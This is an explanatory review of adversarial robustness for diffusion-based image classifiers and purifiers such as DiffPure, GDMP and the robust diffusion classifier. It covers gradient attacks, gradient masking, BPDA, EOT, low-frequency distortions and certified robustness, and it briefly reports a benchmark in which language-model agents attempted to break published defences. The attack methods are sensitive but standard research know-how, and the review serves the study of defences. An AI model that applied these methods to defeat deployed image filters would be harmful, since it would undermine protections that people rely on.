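# Diffusion classifiers, stronger adaptive attacks and certified robustness

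## How a diffusion model classifies images and what attackers can do

A diffusion classifier uses a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, to classify images without further training. It adds noise to an image, checks how well the model removes that noise when given each class label, and chooses the label that works best. These classifiers have drawn interest partly because they seem hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They may be hard to fool, or nobody may have found the right attack yet. To find out, researchers can attack the classifier and count the images it still labels correctly, or they can try to prove that no attack of a given size will succeed.

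### Threat models

Any claim of robustness assumes a limit on the attacker, who could otherwise replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. This limit is called the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of images the attacker may submit. Given an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance $d$ and a size $\epsilon$, the attacker may submit any image $z$ with $d(x,z)\le\epsilon$. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives $z$ a wrong label.

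Most robustness work on diffusion classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked their classifiers under three threat models. The first, ℓ∞ with size 8/255, lets the attacker change every number, but none by more than about 0.031. The second, ℓ2 with size 0.5, lets the attacker distribute the change freely as long as the square root of the summed squared changes is at most 0.5. Each model allows some changes that the other forbids. An ℓ2 attacker may change a single value by 0.5, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

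The third threat model is geometric. Shifting a photograph sideways by a single pixel can put it a large ℓ2 distance from the original, yet a viewer sees the same photograph. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this observation to build an attack called StAdv in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. The attack gives each pixel of the new image a small displacement and reads its colour from the displaced position in the original, interpolating between the four nearest pixels. It then adjusts the displacements to produce a wrong label while keeping the distortion smooth, so that neighbouring pixels move by similar amounts in similar directions. StAdv succeeded 98.84% of the time against an undefended network that labelled 95.82% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Xiao and colleagues penalized rough distortions but set no hard limit, whereas Chen and colleagues ran the attack for 100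 steps with a bound of 0.05.

Testing under several threat models matters because defences tend to work only against the kinds of attack they were designed for. The standard defence is adversarial training, which teaches a network to label adversarial examples correctly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one network trained this way on ℓ∞ examples labelled 70.90% of the test images correctly under ℓ∞ attack, but only 2.93% under StAdv.

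A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. The usual assumption is the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw when it runs.

### From added noise to a class label

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling pictures. The forward process takes a clean image $x$ and produces a series of noisier and noisier copies,

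$$x_t = x + \sigma_t\,\epsilon,\qquad t=1,\dots,T,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ grows with $t$ until hardly anything of the image remains. (Many models also shrink the image as the noise grows, which changes the bookkeeping and not the idea.) The forward process is a fixed recipe with nothing to learn. The learning happens in a denoising network $h_\theta(x_t,\sigma_t,y)$, which receives the noisy copy, the noise level and a class label $y$, and returns a guess at the clean image. Some authors train the network to guess the noise instead. Since the clean image equals $x_t-\sigma_t\epsilon$, a guess at one is a guess at the other, and the two squared errors differ only by the factor $\sigma_t^2$.

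A classifier needs something more from the model, namely $p(x\mid y)$, the likelihood of this image given that class. For a diffusion model this is an integral over every series of noisy images that could have led to $x$, and nobody can compute it. What one can compute is a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\log p(x\mid y)\;\ge\;-\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\big\lVert h_\theta(x_t,\sigma_t,y)-x\big\rVert_2^2\Big]+C .$$

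So the bound is a constant that does not depend on the class, minus a weighted reconstruction error. To compute this error, we add noise to the image, let the network restore it under label $y$, and measure the squared difference from the original. We then average over the random noise and sum over the noise levels with weights $w_t$. We call the result the loss of class $y$, written $L(x,y)$. A low loss means that the label helped the network restore the image.

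The derivation of the bound gives a specific weight for each noise level, but published classifiers use other weights. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, weighted all noise levels equally, as their models' training had done, and found that other choices reduced accuracy. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, chose a hand-designed function that decreases steeply as the noise level rises. "Diffusion classifier" therefore refers to a family of methods, and an attack or proof that holds for one may not carry over to another with different weights.

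The remaining step is Bayes' theorem, which turns the likelihood of an image given a class into the probability of a class given the image:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(x\mid k)\,p(k)} .$$

With a uniform prior each of the $K$ classes has $p(y)=1/K$ before anyone looks at the image, and these factors cancel. If one now puts the ELBO where the log-likelihood should stand, the constant $C$ cancels as well and the diffusion classifier is complete:

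$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{-L(x,y)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-L(x,k)}} .$$

Suppose a diffusion classifier has only two candidate labels for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, and the losses are 2.0 for Great Pyrenees and 2.7 for Samoyed. Then $e^{-2.0}\approx0.135$ and $e^{-2.7}\approx0.067$, so Great Pyrenees gets a probability of $0.135/(0.135+0.067)\approx0.67$. The probability depends only on the difference between the losses, so losses of 12.0 and 12.7 would give the same result. An attacker who wants the answer "Samoyed" has to change the photograph, within the threat model, until Samoyed has the lower loss.

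The scale of the losses also affects the class probabilities. Multiplying both losses by ten, to 20 and 27, leaves the label unchanged but raises its probability to 0.999. Published versions of the classifier use different scales, because some divide the loss by the number of pixel values and others don't, so their class probabilities are not directly comparable.

The formula is also only approximate. Chen and colleagues prove it on the condition that the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood vanishes for every class. An equal gap for every class would also suffice, since it would cancel like the constant. A trained model may not meet either condition, and an attacker can search for images on which the gap is wide for the right class and narrow for a wrong one.

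A diffusion classifier may resist attack better than an ordinary, discriminative classifier because a diffusion model has to account for the whole image. A discriminative classifier learns only to tell the classes apart, so it can rely on shortcuts, features that separate the training images but that a small change can upset. Chen and colleagues also worked out how an ideal diffusion model, one with the smallest possible loss on a given set of images, would classify an input. Its score for a class depends on how far the input lies from the real examples of that class, and a perturbation too small to notice hardly changes those distances. Real models are some way from this ideal, so this is good reason to hope they are robust, but not much more.

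### The cost of asking about every class

The denoising network takes the class label as an input, so each pass reconstructs the image under one label at one noise level. A classifier with $K$ classes and $T$ noise levels therefore needs $K\times T$ passes per image. With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, that is 10,000 passes, compared with one for an ordinary classifier.

Both of the 2023 papers, which dealt with classification without attacks, found ways to reduce the computation. The most effective is to use the same noisy copies for every class. The reconstruction error varies widely from one draw of noise to the next, but Li and colleagues observed that the difference between two labels, which is all that classification requires, is much steadier when both are tested on the same draw. In Clark and Jaini's experiments, shared noise cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about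 100, and dropping implausible classes early gave a further eight- to tenfold reduction. Even so, Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on a graphics card to classify one image from a dataset of pet breeds, and about 1,000 seconds for one from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the last layer of the network so that it predicts the noise for all classes in one pass, which reduces the computation to $T$ passes but requires training a new model. They also tried skipping noise levels, which hardly affected accuracy on clean images but markedly reduced accuracy under attack. A shortcut that works well in ordinary use can therefore make the classifier easier to attack.

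Attacking the classifier also takes a lot of compute, and so does testing it honestly. Chen and colleagues used 512 images from the CIFAR-10 test set because a full evaluation would have taken too much compute. The extra compute an attacker needs should not count as protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

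### Adaptive attacks and masked gradients

The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a function $J$ that is large when the classifier errs, computes how $J$ changes with each pixel value, takes a small step in the direction that increases it, and pulls the image back inside the threat model if the step has left it. For the ℓ∞ model one step reads

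$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}J(x_i,y))\big),$$

with step size $\alpha$, and the attacker repeats it tens or thousands of times.

A fixed attack of this kind is a weak test because a designer can, knowingly or not, build a defence that stops only that attack. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. Adaptive attacks can also be weak tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of their designers had run adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen using only well-known techniques. Often the designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. One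 of the thirteen was a generative classifier, an older relative of the diffusion classifier that also models the whole image and compares how likely it is under each class.

The most common reason for a misleading test is gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong only because the attacker's gradients are missing, noisy or misleading. PGD usually takes $J$ to be the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, and with two classes its gradient contains the probability of the wrong class as a factor. In the dog example, with losses of 2.0 and 2.7, that factor is 0.33. Multiplying the losses by a thousand turns it into $e^{-700}$, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. The classifier gives every image the same label as before and is no safer, but the attack has no direction to follow, so the image appears robust. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence.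 Its gradients vanished almost everywhere, and just dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a single conference, all claiming white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. They also listed symptoms, still useful today, any of which shows that something is wrong with a test: random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, an attack without access to the weights beats one with access, or an attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images.

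Attackers have two standard tools against defences that mask gradients. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the defence unchanged but, when computing the gradient, replaces any step whose derivative is missing or hard to compute with a simple, smooth function. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles defences that use random numbers by averaging the gradient over many random draws, so that the attack targets the defence's typical behaviour rather than its behaviour on a single draw.

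BPDA and EOT have both overturned claims that could easily be made about a diffusion classifier. PixelDefend used a generative model to move a suspicious image to a more probable one nearby before an ordinary network classified it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of about 8/255, and dismissed an attack on the whole pipeline as requiring too much computation and its gradients as unusable. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce the accuracy to 9%. Another defence resized and padded images at random, and its paper called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

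Attackers need both tools against diffusion classifiers. These classifiers draw random noise every time they run. The robust diffusion classifier (RDC) of Chen and colleagues also begins by adjusting the image to make it more likely under the model. The exact gradient of this step, called likelihood maximization, requires second derivatives.

To make tests comparable, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are improved versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One follows the cross-entropy, and the other follows a function that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses none, so gradient masking does not block it. AutoAttack was run on more than 50 published classifiers and gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for all but two of them. For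 13, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

Croce and Hein present the AutoAttack battery as the minimum that any new defence should pass, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated at all. These views are compatible, since a defence that fails AutoAttack is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, therefore excludes defences with randomness or an optimization loop at test time. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the models on the leaderboard rely on adversarial training.

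### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

An attack experiment measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack. When a tester runs several attacks, an image should count as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them, so adding another attack can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. Testers would like to know the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the threat model, and robust accuracy is only an upper bound on that share. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting imbalance, in which a defender has to show that no attack succeeds while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

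Upper estimates of robustness have often proved too high. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Attacks may also come to require less human work. The same paper tested language-model agents by giving them the papers and code of 51 defence implementations and asking for working attacks, and the best agent succeeded on 21% of them. The paper cautions that success on its simplified set-ups does not definitively break a defence. The agents used language models from early 2025 or before, which newer models have since surpassed.

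A certificate is a proof that the classifier's label for a given image stays the same under every perturbation smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5, for example, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least 0.5. The proof may rely on a limit to how fast the classifier's output can change, or on randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. A valid certificate holds against any attack within its threat model, including attacks that nobody has thought of. It guarantees nothing about attacks outside that model, so an ℓ2 certificate may not cover a StAdv distortion that looks as slight as the perturbations it does cover.

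Suppose a classifier gets 23 of 100 test images wrong, either without an attack or under attacks of ℓ2 size 0.5, and is proven robust on 50 of them at the same size. The true number of robust images is then between 50 and 77. Better attacks can lower the upper bound, and better proofs can raise the lower one. These bounds are valid only if both figures are for the same classifier and threat model. This is easy to overlook with diffusion classifiers, because the versions that people have attacked are not always the ones with the strongest proofs.

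Chen, Dong and colleagues, who built the robust diffusion classifier, write in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) that diffusion classifiers had done very well under attack, but that a full theory of their robustness was missing, "raising concerns about their vulnerability to stronger future attacks". They ask whether the experiments had overestimated that robustness.

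## What stronger attacks did to diffusion purification

The worry about diffusion classifiers comes largely from diffusion purification, an earlier defence that cleans an image with a diffusion model and then passes it to an ordinary classifier. In 2022 the best-known purifier, DiffPure, appeared to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of about 71%. Later attacks under the same threat model lowered this to below 50%, and a stricter way of counting errors lowered it to below 20%.

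### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a defence with two steps. DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise to the input $x_a$, which may or may not be adversarial:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon .$$

The time $t^*$ ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ increases. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses $t^*=0.1$. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about a hundred small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one, and an ordinary classifier labels the resulting image. Neither network has to train on adversarial examples, so anyone can put DiffPure in front of an existing classifier.

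The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation so that the denoiser can then restore a natural image. Nie and colleagues supported this idea with two theorems. Under the first, the distributions of adversarial and clean images grow more alike as noise is added to both. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$. So $t^*$ has to be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve what the picture shows.

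Neither theorem implies that the classifier will label the purified image correctly. The first concerns whole distributions, but an attacker works on one image at a time. The bound in the second is smallest at $t^*=0$, so minimizing it alone would mean not purifying at all. The evidence for DiffPure therefore came from experiments.

In those experiments, DiffPure reached 70.64% accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.24%. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure reached 71.29%. It also did well against attacks not used in adversarial training. With a third classifier, its accuracy under StAdv was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples.

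Nie and colleagues built an adaptive attack to test their purifier. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs a constant amount of memory. The result is close to the true gradient only if the solver's numerical errors are small. Because purification is random, they averaged the gradient over 20 draws.

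In one of their own comparisons, they replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this to mean that randomness protects the classifier, but it could also mean that randomness had made their attack weaker.

### Better gradients

Gradient checkpointing lets an attacker compute exact gradients with less memory but more time, by storing a few intermediate results and recomputing the others as needed. Chen and colleagues used it to attack DiffPure, with 200 steps of PGD, ten random draws per step and a large step size of 1/255. Robust accuracy with WideResNet-70-16 fell from 71.29% to 44.53%, and under StAdv it was 12.89%. Their main results show a smaller drop under ℓ2 attack, from 80.60% to 75.59%, but another run in the same paper with a similar set-up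 gives 55.47%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, DiffPure labelled only 39.06% of clean images correctly and 7.81% of attacked ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that even a little noise erases the details that separate such similar classes.

Other groups reached similar figures with different attacks. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a purification with far fewer denoising steps, then tested the resulting images on the full purification. This brought DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 down to 48.28%. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, added objectives at intermediate denoising steps to disrupt the whole process, and reached 46.88%. They also found that purifiers using little noise were vulnerable because their gradients were easier to compute, while a lot of noise ruined accuracy on clean images.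 If a defence gets stronger as its gradients get harder to compute, some of its strength may be gradient masking. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, also describes the earlier tests of DiffPure as insufficient, and uses full gradients with many random draws.

BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. It usually replaces the purifier's gradient with that of the identity function, as if the image had passed through unchanged. The choice of gradient made a large difference for GDMP, a purifier that pulls each denoising step back towards the original input. The GDMP paper reported 90.06% accuracy under an attack that ignored the defence, but accuracy fell to 75.59% under BPDA and 24.53% under Lee and Kim's method.

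*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation based on how much each defense changes a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change it, so the identity function approximates them reasonably well. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so a gradient that ignores those changes points in the wrong direction.

### Where the robustness came from

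Chen and colleagues found that enough of the attacker's perturbation survived purification to mislead the classifier, even though their attacks could not make the diffusion model produce an image of a different class. They therefore blamed DiffPure's weakness largely on the discriminative classifier that follows it. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities* also suggest that perturbations survive purification, which seldom restores a classifier's original response and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation.

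Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, examined the role of randomness by giving the attacker the purifier's random numbers, which a white-box attacker normally lacks. This turns the purifier into a fixed function. From this "deterministic white-box" test, they concluded that purifiers rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and cannot purify adversarial perturbations. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' result for the deterministic version of DiffPure.

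A real attacker would not know the random numbers, so the test is better for diagnosis than for measuring security. Randomness could still be a legitimate defence if no single perturbation worked for most draws. Liu and colleagues nonetheless recommend giving the diffusion model real purification ability by training it on adversarial perturbations reshaped to resemble Gaussian noise. This gives up some of DiffPure's original appeal, because DiffPure's networks never had to be trained on attacks.

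### DiffBreak and the denoiser as a target

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, place the weakness in the purifier itself. The usual argument for purification assumes a perfect denoiser. For such a denoiser, the probability of turning input $x$ into output $\hat x_0$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\hat x_0\mid x)\;\propto\; p(\hat x_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\lVert \hat x_0-x\rVert_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

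where $p$ is the density of natural images. An output is likely if it is close to the input and looks natural, so an image that still carries an adversarial pattern should be very unlikely. A trained denoiser only approximates this ideal, and an attacker can look for inputs where the approximation is bad.

Their theorem says that an ordinary gradient attack already does this. Write $\tau$ for the whole sequence of images that the purifier passes through, ending in $\hat x_0$. The probability of a wrong label is then

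$$Q(x)=\int \Pr(\text{wrong label}\mid \hat x_0)\;p(\tau\mid x)\,d\tau .$$

The classifier's response to a given output $\hat x_0$ is fixed. The input $x$ appears only in $p(\tau\mid x)$, so an attacker can change only the probability that the purifier follows each sequence $\tau$. The attack works by making the denoiser more likely to produce images that the classifier gets wrong. To estimate the gradient of $Q$, it purifies $N$ copies of the image, backpropagates through each and averages the results. The variance of this estimate shrinks as $1/N$.

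The theorem's calculation applies to any smooth, random preprocessing step, not only to diffusion purification. Kassis and colleagues describe the attack as optimizing the denoiser's weights, but the weights stay fixed and only the network's behaviour on the altered input changes. The calculation doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed, but it does undermine the idea that the purifier is a fixed filter that an attacker can only try to evade. It is also compatible with Chen and colleagues' explanation, because an attack can steer the denoiser towards an image that still looks like a cat to a person but that the classifier labels as something else.

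*DiffBreak*'s more practical contribution is a set of corrections to attack code. Kassis and colleagues report faults in all the earlier checkpointing implementations. One was a rounding problem in which a widely used software library stored time values in a slightly different form from the surrounding code, so the recomputed denoising steps took place at slightly wrong times. The errors accumulated over DiffPure's hundred steps, and in a test on one CIFAR-10 image the error in the gradient grew as large as the gradient itself. Another fault was that earlier attacks averaged over too few draws, typically 10 to 20. The gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws, and the new code can process 128 at once.

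GDMP uses the original input at every denoising step, which gives the input a second way to affect the result. Earlier attacks ignored this effect. Accounting for it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default.

Kassis and colleagues first applied the corrected gradients under the old rule of purifying the finished adversarial image once and recording the label. With WideResNet-28-10 and only ten attack steps, DiffPure fell to 48.05% and GDMP to 19.53%. Liu and colleagues had reported 62.11% for DiffPure, also with supposedly exact gradients, but longer attacks by Lee and Kim and by DiffAttack had already brought it at least as low as 48.05%. Kassis and colleagues argue that DiffAttack's extra objectives contributed little, since plain AutoAttack with correct gradients comes within about a point of it.

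### One purification, ten or a majority

The lowest robust accuracies come from changing what counts as a successful attack. A purifier may label the same image differently each time it runs, so a single run is an unreliable test, and an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one wrong label. *DiffBreak* therefore adopts a worst-case count from DiffHammer, another attack on purifiers. At every attack step, the tester purifies ten copies of the image, and the attack succeeds if any copy is mislabeled. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this count is 17.19%.

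The 17.19% figure mixes the effect of the perturbation with the effect of repeated tries. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of an image's purified copies correctly. The chance that it labels ten copies correctly is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, even if the attacker only resubmits the image. Kassis and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images with one purification only, so the fall from 89.06% to 17.19% overstates the effect of the perturbation. A service that lets anyone resubmit an image without limit does face this risk, but the figure is not comparable with the robust accuracy of a classifier that gives nearly the same answer every time.

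They also tested a better way to use a purifier, by purifying several copies of each image and taking the majority label. An attacker then has to cause most of the copies to be misclassified. The table gives Kassis and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16, as percentages of 256 test images.

| Attack and counting rule | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack, majority of 10 | 91.02 | 92.19 |
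| ℓ∞ attack, one copy at each step | 35.16 | 8.59 |
| ℓ∞ attack, any error among 10 copies | 17.19 | 7.03 |
| ℓ∞ attack, majority of 10 | 39.45 | 16.80 |
| ℓ∞ attack, majority of 128 | 47.72 | 32.81 |
| Low-frequency attack, majority of 128 | 3.13 | 0.39 |

Voting over 128 copies helped the defender even though the attacker also averaged the gradient over 128 draws instead of ten, so weak attacks did not account for all of the benefit of randomness. Accurate gradients still mattered a great deal under the majority rule, since BPDA, which only approximates the gradient, left DiffPure with 72.27% robust accuracy at ten copies. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and a majority vote over eight copies, the purifiers kept between 29.69% and 32.83%.

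With 256 images, a figure near 40% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and *DiffBreak* gives no error bars. That error hardly affects a fall from 71% to 39%, but it matters when comparing similar attacks. Under the majority rule, exact gradients beat Lee and Kim's approximation by 4.3 points, or 11 images. Kassis and colleagues call this unequivocal proof of exact gradients' advantage.

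### Smooth distortions

The attack in the last row of the table, by Kassis and colleagues, adapts a method for removing watermarks from images. It passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and it learns separate weights for every pixel. Attacks that adjust each pixel separately tend to produce a fine, grainy pattern, which the purifier's noise easily covers. The filters produce a distortion that varies smoothly across the image, so random noise does less to hide it. Instead of an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, the attack has a limit of 0.05 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity.

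On ImageNet, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero with all three classifiers tested, even with a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, putting an adversarially trained network behind DiffPure did not help, and accuracy was 0.78%. *TARO* (2026) repeats the attack on CIFAR-10 and finds 0.0% accuracy for two simple purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure. It also proposes a purifier that did substantially better, but so far the evidence comes from the designers' own test, as it did for DiffPure in 2022.

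The low-frequency results cannot be compared with the ℓ∞ figures, because the distorted images may lie far outside the 8/255 limit. The claim that people would not notice the distortion is based on a similarity threshold from earlier work and on example images. But Nie and colleagues presented DiffPure as a defence that makes no assumption about the form of the attack, and these results are strong evidence against that broader claim.

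MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, had a higher reported robust accuracy than any of these, at 92.67% on CIFAR-10. It generates a fresh image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Standard software supplies no usable gradient through that guidance, so the gradient from output to input had been missing entirely. With it restored, an ℓ∞ attack reduced robust accuracy to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 and 2.73% under the worst-case count.

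### Could AI agents find such attacks?

Finding these faults took experts years, and much of the work was debugging. If AI agents could do the same, published defences would face stronger attacks much sooner. Carlini and colleagues tested agents on both real defences and simplified ones resembling homework exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, while a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code, where the rounding error and the missing derivatives had occurred.

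These results are from March 2025, so they are better read as a lower bound on what agents can do now than as an estimate of it. They also don't show whether an agent could have produced *DiffBreak*, which required both noticing that other attacks gave wrong gradients and writing a new attack.

### How far the lesson carries over

A diffusion classifier depends on the same kind of denoising network as a purifier, with the same kind of flaws. The theorem in *DiffBreak* concerns the images a purifier produces, so it does not transfer directly to a plain diffusion classifier, which only compares reconstruction errors and produces no images.

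Doing without a separate discriminative classifier may improve robustness. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping DiffPure's purification and replacing the network behind it with a diffusion classifier. Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose from 53.52% to 69.92%. A better denoiser does not seem to explain the gain, since DiffPure stayed at about 42% when they gave it the newer diffusion model that their own classifiers use. However, ordinary DiffPure scored nine points higher in the replacement test than the 44.53% in their main experiment, so the attack may have been too weak and both figures from the replacement test too high.

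Chen and colleagues also measured how much the gradients vary. They computed the gradient ten times for each of 100 images, and for the diffusion classifier the cosine similarity was about 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. They reported that DiffPure's randomness was more than 640 times as high. An attacker on a diffusion classifier therefore needs little averaging. The gradient is also simpler to compute, because the classifier adds up the errors of separate denoising passes instead of running a hundred in sequence. AutoAttack can run on it directly, without the checkpointing code in which Kassis and colleagues found many faults. Noisy gradients and wrong gradients, two of the main reasons for DiffPure's inflated scores, are thus much less of a problem for a plain diffusion classifier.

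This makes the test more trustworthy, but it does not make the classifier more robust. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the plain diffusion classifier kept only 35.94% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, less than DiffPure. The robust diffusion classifier, which adds likelihood maximization, reached 75.67%. Chen and colleagues describe likelihood maximization as a new kind of purification. Like GDMP and MimicDiffusion, it computes gradients inside the defence, so an exact attack needs second derivatives. Their default attack on it was BPDA, which approximates the step's derivative with the identity. This approximation may be better here than it was for DiffPure, because likelihood maximization can move each pixel value by at most 8/255. But a step that changes an image only slightly can still have a derivative far from the identity. The history of purification is therefore most relevant to this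 step, which accounts for about 40 points of the robust diffusion classifier's ℓ∞ accuracy.

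## Attacks on diffusion classifiers so far

Chen and colleagues tested likelihood maximization for gradient masking and found no sign of it. Another group later placed the same step in front of an ordinary network, attacked it with exact gradients, and reduced robust accuracy to about 16%. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on the complete robust diffusion classifier, so its best-known score, 75.67%, still depends on its designers' own tests.

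### How likelihood maximization works

A diffusion model is trained on natural images, and an adversarial perturbation can produce an image unlike any of them. The model's losses are then unreliable for identifying the class. Chen and colleagues therefore use the model to adjust the image before passing it to the diffusion classifier.

The adjustment looks for a nearby image $\hat x$ that the model finds more likely. The method again uses the ELBO in place of the likelihood, this time without a class label, and minimizes a reconstruction error:

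$$\min_{\hat x}\;\ell(\hat x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\rVert_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \hat x-x\rVert_\infty\le\eta .$$

Here $x$ is the submitted image, $\hat x_t$ is a noisy copy of the adjusted image, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the version of the denoising network that predicts the noise. The budget $\eta$ is 8/255.

Each step adds noise at a randomly drawn level to the current image and measures the network's error in predicting that noise. It then moves the image in the direction that reduces this error and clips each pixel value to within $\eta$ of its original value. The robust diffusion classifier takes five such steps. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a step size of 0.1 and noise levels between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. The procedure is essentially projected gradient descent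 used for defence. After an attacker has changed the image to increase the classifier's loss, the defender changes it again to reduce the diffusion model's loss.

The defender's budget equals that of the ℓ∞ attacker, so likelihood maximization could in principle undo a perturbation completely. It could also make the perturbation worse, because the method doesn't have access to the correct label. If an attack has made an image of a cat slightly more dog-like under the model, the most likely image nearby may be even more dog-like. An adjustment in the wrong direction can leave the image as much as 16/255 from the original.

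### The designers' results

Chen and colleagues used AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests, with BPDA to approximate the derivative of likelihood maximization. They used StAdv for the geometric test. The table gives the percentage of their 512 CIFAR-10 images that each classifier labelled correctly under attack.

| Classifier | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diffusion classifier | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
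| Robust diffusion classifier | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

Likelihood maximization more than doubles accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but it adds five points under ℓ2 attack and lowers accuracy by four points under StAdv. Most of the robustness to ℓ2 and geometric attacks therefore comes from the plain diffusion classifier.

In the ℓ�x column, likelihood maximization with an ordinary network scored 71.68%, only four points below the 75.67% it scored with a diffusion classifier. With 512 images, the 95% margin on the higher score is about 3.7 points either way, so the true figure under the same attack could be anywhere from 72% to 79%. On these numbers, the choice of classifier after likelihood maximization made little difference.

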